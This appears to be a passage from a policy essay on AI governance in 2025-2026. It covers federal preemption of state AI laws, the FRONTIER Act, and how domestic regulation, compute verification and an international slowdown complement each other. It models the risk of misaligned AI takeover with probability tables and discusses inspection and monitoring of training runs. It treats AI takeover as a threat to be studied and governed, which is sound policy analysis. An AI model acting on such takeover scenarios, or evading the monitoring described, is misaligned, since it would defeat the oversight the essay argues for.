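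President Trump, who wanted "one Federal Standard", then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor a federal agency has the power to override state laws this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Even if EPIC is right about the law, White House pressure can still weaken state bills. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Tennessee legislators gutted a bill on frontier AI after the White House intervened.

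In June 2026, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte offered the draft that borrowed from SB 53 as an actual exchange. In July they narrowed the draft and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | What states could no longer do | What federal law would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Regulate AI models and systems, for ten years | Essentially nothing |
| Discussion draft, June 2026 | Specifically regulate AI development, for three years | Transparency rules, incident reports and licensed auditors |
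| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Add their own duties for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting | Similar rules, plus emergency orders against dangerous models |
| Trahan's proposal, November 2026 | Have weaker rules than the federal ones | A national minimum |

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Bullock makes a better argument for a federal law: state governments can't run a complicated inspection system. In Illinois the AI companies choose and pay their auditors, so he expects auditors to compete to cause the least trouble. A federal agency could license auditors and dismiss bad ones. California also can't do much about a company like xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a very thin safety framework, whereas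 federal officials could set a minimum quality for these frameworks.

Critics object to what the states would lose. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework so far but still opposed it, because courts would probably read its preemption clause broadly. He would accept a one-to-one trade, in which federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents replace only state rules on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act comes close to that trade, and at least one critic of the draft, Nat Purser, welcomed the change in a statement that Capitol Releases published.

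Salib had argued a year earlier that states should accept the modest law on offer, since Congress could override them later if their laws became a real burden. He wrote that one state law doesn't make a patchwork and that other states could copy it. He was largely right about copying, as the three state laws closely resemble each other. His prediction that no federal action was coming "anytime soon" has also partly held up. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee by September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

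The FRONTIER Act would be stronger than any existing state law in several ways. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), breaking its transparency or auditing rules could cost a company up to $1 million per violation per day. The largest developers would need a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety continuously. If a model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, the commerce secretary could suspend its development or internal use, provisionally for 45 days and then for 90 days at a time. Violating such an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

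Other provisions may concern supporters of a high safety standard, though. The outside assessors would apply a cost-benefit test, asking whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. As Bostrom's figures show, such a test can accept a very large chance of disaster. The emergency orders would also become the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026 the government used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. Bullock cites this as a reason to replace improvised powers with a proper law. He has a point, but the new power would have tighter limits.

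The third provision would apply the law to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The official in charge could raise that threshold, but lowering it would apparently take a new act of Congress. This makes the rules easier to loosen than to tighten, unlike those of the Montreal Protocol, which were easier to tighten. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, then after three years developers could match such a model with about 4 × 10^24 operations and fall outside the law.

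Preemption would probably harm an international regime less than state regulation. States can't sign treaties or inspect Chinese data centres, so a regime needs a capable federal agency far more than fifty sets of state rules. A state ban on training superintelligence also isn't obviously a rule about transparency, auditing or incident reports, so courts might decide that the FRONTIER Act doesn't preempt it. The greater loss would be political, because the states are the only American governments that have passed AI safety laws, and advocates who fail in Washington can still try California or New York.

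On 19 November Trahan proposed keeping that option open through "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they protect people more than the federal law does. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves her chances there. But someone would have to decide which laws are more protective, and companies would still face different rules in different states, which is what Obernolte and Trump set out to prevent. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that no preemption law can pass without support from both parties. Republicans have less reason to vote for federal rules that leave states more of their power.

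## What each strategy contributes to the other

Preemption makes weak and strong rules compete by design, but much of the work behind the two strategies doesn't compete. David Manheim, a risk researcher who founded the Israeli nonprofit ALTER, argues that supporters of treaties and supporters of domestic regulation fight each other unnecessarily. Each approach handles problems that the other can't, and both depend on many of the same tools.

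### Research, regulation and treaties

In Manheim's account, researchers supply measurements, definitions and tools, regulators force companies to use them, and treaties remove the incentive to defect and give countries common aims. For example, scientists have to design a test for whether a model would help someone make a dangerous virus. A careful company may then adopt the test voluntarily, but a careless one will do so only if a law requires it. A government that fears falling behind a rival may not enforce that law strictly until the rival has a similar one.

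Manheim sees little reason to harmonise national laws on fraud, discrimination or liability, and thinks international oversight of these areas would be unwieldy. But no country can end a race between countries by regulating only its own companies. He claims only that safety research, national regulation and international treaties can support one another, not that most safety research reduces risk or that most possible treaties would work.

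He agrees with much of Krueger's *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* but considers it an example of an unnecessary fight. Krueger replied that he hadn't meant to set regulation against stopping, and edited his post to make this clearer. Krueger thinks a stop is probably a precondition for any regulation that would slow AI significantly. Once countries no longer had to race, each could regulate AI according to its own values.

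That leaves a disagreement about which should come first. If Krueger is right, national rules will stay weak until there is a treaty, so a treaty would help the rules more than they would help it. One reader of Manheim's argument expected the reverse, and would require safety cases in California first, then in other countries, and build international coordination on top. The record so far fits both views, because states have passed AI laws during a race, but none of those laws has slowed it much.

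### Christiano's case for voluntary policies

Anthropic published the first company safety framework in September 2023. A month later, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had been promoting such frameworks, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary policies don't replace regulation. He wrote that some companies wouldn't adopt them, that oversight would be inadequate, and that the public should demand more safety than companies were likely to volunteer. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) also predicts that voluntary commitments won't be enough, and presents the policies as a first step.

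Christiano supported the policies anyway, because he expected them to make effective regulation more likely. He thought they would show legislators what companies already do, give people practice with the procedures regulators need, and help people accept that AI development may require serious precautions. He would have had "significant reservations" if he had thought they would make regulation harder.

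He was largely right about legislation, since the state laws requiring safety frameworks were much easier to ask for once such frameworks existed. He also hoped the policies would make a pause more likely if safeguards fell behind. That looks less likely now that Anthropic has dropped its promise to hold back unsafe models even if its rivals did not.

Christiano estimated that very good policies of this kind could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. In the discussion under his post, he explained that he was imagining international coordination to regulate AI, so the figure is for the two strategies combined. Even then, he thought people could fairly object to private companies imposing a 1% risk of extinction. He thought a lasting, enforced global pause that also covered hardware would reduce the risk further, but he didn't want it to be the only option considered.

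### What incremental work gives a regime

An international limit requires a quantity that can be measured. In the most concrete recent proposal, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland 2026), companies would regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. The proposal is deliberately modest, since a company could comply while using as much compute as it liked to make AI more capable.

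But Lifland argues that nearly every limit short of switching off the chips depends on such reports. Even a waiting period, which doesn't mention compute, is easy to break if a company can run the new model on chips that nobody monitors. International limits would have the same weakness. Auditors who had learned to trace every chip-hour at an American company would know what to ask for at a Chinese one, although a government that controlled the building could obstruct them in ways a company can't. Lifland has medium confidence in his argument.

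Capability tests are useful for some regimes but not others. The AI 2040 plan's rising ceiling needs an agreed measure of capability. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests an index that combines many benchmarks, including private ones that companies can't train for. Krueger's objection that each country could build AI to fool the other's tests applies here too. A treaty that dismantled the chip supply chain would need few such tests, so someone who favours such a treaty will see less value in evaluation research.

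A regime would also need inspectors. The closest thing to a training programme for them is the work that embedded evaluators are now starting at AI companies, because people who spend a year reading a company's logs learn where it could hide a training run. IFP recommends that national AI institutes develop verification methods together and that the United States use its new dialogue with China to prepare them. Governments can take both steps without a treaty, and doing so would shorten the delay if they suddenly wanted one.

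Institutions take years to build, so Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should prepare to regulate before they know how strict to be. They recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, secure sharing of information with allies, and the capacity to test models before release. They also recommend letting regulators update legal definitions faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and the burden on companies would be negligible.

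Winter and Bullock don't support a high safety standard now. They think the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks, and they worry that strict rules would drive development to places with less oversight. Their proposal is therefore politically useful to supporters of an international regime, because legislators can back it without believing that a catastrophe is likely. But the burdens it imposes are too small to provide extra time, and sharing information with allies won't reveal what is happening in a Chinese data centre.

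Some institution-building may already be starting. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said in July 2026 that the industry and the Trump administration could soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American brokers. Such a regulator would be much more useful to treaty negotiators if its staff could enter a company without permission and share findings with foreign inspectors than if it only collected paperwork.

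Safety research makes use of the time that a regime provides. A ten-year halt in which nobody learned how to align AI would leave the original problem almost intact. How much research can achieve in that time is disputed. A reader of Christiano's post called his tenfold estimate "wild", because the outcome might depend mostly on how hard alignment is. The reader expected even a strong treaty to lower the risk only from about 60% to 50%. Christiano answered that a pause of many years, with a thousand times the usual effort, could cut the risk a great deal. The reader initially thought that effort would remove only about 5% of the risk, but later raised this to perhaps 20%.

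Incremental work also provides a fallback if talks fail or a deal doesn't last. Lifland puts the chance that an international slowdown or pause dissolves or becomes badly impaired within five years at roughly 35–40%, with wide uncertainty. Any alignment methods, security measures and emergency plans developed by then would still be available when the race resumed.

Like Kokotajlo, he prefers a slowdown to a halt partly because of this risk of collapse. If a slowdown ended after three years, researchers would have spent those years using and studying better AI, whereas a halt would have yielded much less. Critics reply that current AI isn't good at the kinds of work that would speed up the hardest alignment research.

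### What a regime gives incremental work

Time matters most to safety researchers when AI is already very useful for research but can't yet overpower people. According to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, Lifland estimates that the time between AI that fully automates coding and AI that could take over would be about one year in a race and about six under the AI 2040 plan. Under the plan, a safety team could spend months on an experiment that it would otherwise have to finish in weeks or skip.

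A regime would also relieve companies of some competitive pressure. Suppose researchers found a safer way to build AI that needed ten times as much compute for the same ability. A company that adopted it alone would fall far behind. In this example from Lifland and colleagues, a binding limit on risk for every company would give all of them a reason to agree on the safer method. Anthropic's unwillingness to adopt the longer waiting period alone is a smaller case of the same problem.

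An agreement could spread good national rules to countries that would otherwise ignore them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI. Countries without certified rules couldn't import advanced chips. A law first written in California or the EU could therefore become a condition for importing those chips. This would give countries that need foreign chips a strong reason to comply, but China might respond by investing more in its own chips.

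Finally, a regime could give researchers and auditors a target. Each company now mostly decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a legal limit of 1% existential risk per month. That comes to about 11% over a year, far laxer than the standards for reactors or airliners, but assessors would at least have to produce a number and defend it. A treaty with a much lower limit would make clear how much their evidence has to improve.

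### When success at one strategy lowers the value of the other

Contributions in both directions don't prove that the strategies strengthen each other overall. Let q be the chance that an international regime comes into force, a the risk of catastrophe if it does, and b the risk if it doesn't. The total risk is

R = q·a + (1 − q)·b

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 5%, b is 40% and q is 10%, so R is 36.5%. If incremental work cuts b to 35%, R falls to 32%. Even if the same work removed every chance of a regime, R would be 35%, still below the original 36.5%.

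The result changes if a regime is fairly likely. With q at 40%, R starts at 26%. Cutting b to 35% lowers R to 23%, but if the work also reduces q to 30%, R returns to 26%.

| Chance of a regime (q) | R when b is 40% | R when b is 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 35% |
| 10% | 36.5% | 32% |
| 30% | 29.5% | 26% |
| 40% | 26% | 23% |

If neither strategy affects the other's chances, they are what economists call substitutes, meaning that success at one makes the other less valuable. Safety work that helps only without a regime matters less if a regime is likely. Cutting b by five points lowers R by 4.5 points when q is 10%, but by only 3 when q is 40%. A regime also matters less if the world without one is fairly safe. Raising q from 10% to 40% lowers R by 10.5 points when b is 40%, but by only 9 when b is 35%.

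Strategies that are substitutes don't have to conflict, since both still lower the risk. But for the two strategies to strengthen each other, incremental work has to raise q or lower a. Cutting a from 5% to 2%, for example, lowers R by 0.3 points when q is 10% and by 1.2 points when q is 40%, so this kind of work becomes more valuable as a regime becomes more likely.

Some incremental work, such as audited compute reports, can raise q by making a deal easier to check. Alignment research lowers both a and b. A company's plan for using its six-month lead lowers b but has almost no other effect. If compute reports cut b by one percentage point and raised q from 10% to 13%, R would fall by about 1.9 points, and more than half of that drop would come from the higher chance of a regime.

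The fallback is also more valuable if deals fail as often as Lifland estimates. Suppose a regime has a 40% chance of collapsing, after which the risk is again 40%. Then a is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40%, or 19%. With q at 40%, cutting b by five points now lowers R by 3.8 points instead of 3. This probably overstates the effect, because his estimate includes deals that weaken without ending. The strategies are still substitutes, though weaker ones.

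Estimates published by the AI 2040 plan's supporters can replace the invented numbers. The risks in the table are Lifland's median estimates, which assume that someone attempts each course of action from early 2029. The odds come from Hamamoto, who reports the range of estimates from five of the plan's authors.

| Course of action | Risk of misaligned AI takeover | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|
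| Verified international slowdown | 28% | 3–15% |
| Sabotage of Chinese AI projects, with the time spent on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| US domestic regulation, with measures such as export controls | 55% | 8–25% |
| Leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 60% | 10–20% |
| Race at nearly full speed | 75% | 25–50% |

At the midpoints of the odds, q is about 9%. The average risk across the other four courses of action, b, is about 65%, and a is 28%. Lowering b by one point then lowers R by 0.91 points, while raising q by one point lowers R by 0.37 points. A supporter of the plan who accepts these estimates should therefore prefer incremental work unless lowering b by a point is more than about two and a half times as hard as raising q by a point.

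Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, and even people who want an international deal disagree widely about a. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at 15%, while the reader who expected a treaty to leave a 50% risk would see little point in raising q. But the table shows why supporters of a deal can still care about domestic law. Lifland estimates that domestic regulation would remove 20 percentage points of the risk from a full-speed race, before any agreement with China.

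### Money, staff, attention and legitimacy

The formula leaves out costs, and the strategies compete for resources. Hamamoto reports that the AI Futures Project gets most of its money from one fund and one major individual donor, so one funder's opinion can determine what gets done. Using the illustrative figures, a donor who thinks a regime has a 10% chance should demand about 2.6 extra percentage points of q for each point of reduction in b given up. If the donor thinks the chance is 40%, about 1.7 points is enough. Donors should therefore shift money towards securing a regime, and towards work that lowers a, as a deal becomes more likely.

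Experts on treaty law and experts on neural networks rarely compete for the same jobs, but companies, national regulators and an international inspectorate would all want the few people who can spot problems in the records of a training run. Companies can usually pay them the most. Training more people to do this work helps both strategies.

Politicians' attention is harder to expand. Tegmark told the Canadian parliamentary committee that he would start with an easy victory on child safety, on which he said about 95% of American Republicans and Democrats agree, according to openparliament.ca. Once legislators treat AI companies like other companies, he expects them to add standards on biological weapons and loss of control. This attempt to raise q with a small step relies almost entirely on precedent, because a child-safety law needn't create inspectors or ways to measure dangerous abilities.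 The evidence that one law leads to a much stricter one is weak.

Cooperating with AI companies can also make them look more responsible than they are. In 2023 some campaigners for a halt complained that safety researchers were praising company policies in public while privately believing that all progress towards AGI should stop. The campaigners said this made their position look fringe, and that Amodei used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as extreme. Christiano, who shared part of the worry, thought the phrase "responsible scaling" might give people a false sense of security and might be the wrong name.

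Commenters on Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* disagreed about whether policy statements should mention that a well-enforced global pause would be safer. One wanted every detailed statement to mention it, because otherwise influential people won't learn that experts would ideally want a pause. Another thought campaigns suffer when scientists have to endorse the most extreme policy, and compared this to making climate scientists call for the end of capitalism. The first replied that one can say a policy would work without endorsing it. That seems right, and Christiano's post does this in a few sentences. Speaking this openly is harder for an evaluator whose access depends on a company's goodwill, which is another reason for laws that guarantee access.

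The AI Futures Project accepts that choosing the lesser evil is generally correct but refuses to advocate a strategy with such a high chance of extinction or dictatorship. It wants people to ask for something good, which might happen if enough of them do. Its staff also write detailed advice on how American companies could slow down. They seem to limit the conflict between this advice and their refusal by saying openly that the advice is insufficient.

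### Plans that combine both

The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* finds a kernel of truth in many rival plans, from international coordination to export controls, and blames some of the disagreement on people talking past each other. Its staff have since worked out the most detailed sequence for combining them. In the AI 2040 scenario, the international deal comes before serious domestic regulation. A month after publishing it, Lifland and colleagues suggested that it may be better to start at home, with rules that grow more ambitious:

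1. A temporary pause on capability gains. Companies could, for example, have to use all their compute to serve customers.
2. Either minimum shares of compute for harmless uses, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, or a rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research.
3. A maximum level of risk, which outside assessors would enforce.

The safety research would have to be public, with few exceptions. This would avoid much of the difficulty of deciding what counts as safety research, because a company that used its share for capability research would give the results to its rivals. The paper presents the risk limit as the ideal but puts it last because it takes longest to prepare and depends on subjective judgments that a bad government could abuse.

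Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a domestic rule limiting capability research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the time to set up a more durable regime, either the AI 2040 plan or MIRI's halt.

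A year is also a short time for the diplomacy. The monitoring equipment in the AI 2040 plan would take another one to two years to develop, so governments that began work on it only when the cap took effect might run out of time. They could start with cruder inspections, but the sequence works much better if verification research and auditor training begin before anyone has agreed to slow down, so this incremental work clearly raises q.

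Lifland's fallback, a slow resumption of American development if China insists on racing, is more doubtful. It includes efforts to slow China down, and the fullest version involves sabotage. He estimates that it carries a 50% risk of takeover, only five points less than domestic regulation without sabotage, and that difference doesn't account for the danger of war. Hamamoto reports that the people behind the plan have "complicated feelings" about it and fear that a government might carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown. China would know about the fallback during the talks, which could make a deal more attractive to Beijing or convince it that the American pause was a trick.

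*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* combines the strategies differently. Countries would first regulate training by the amount of compute it uses, requiring risk assessments, advance approval and reports from data centres. An international agency would then harmonise these rules and enforce them by controlling access to chips, while the United States and its allies did their frontier training in one joint project. This would end much of the competition among Western companies and could begin without China. But China would face an allied project to build the most advanced AI and a ban on buying the chips to match it, which is close to what it already calls containment. The AI Futures Project's sequence would require more of American companies at the start but give China a better reason to join.
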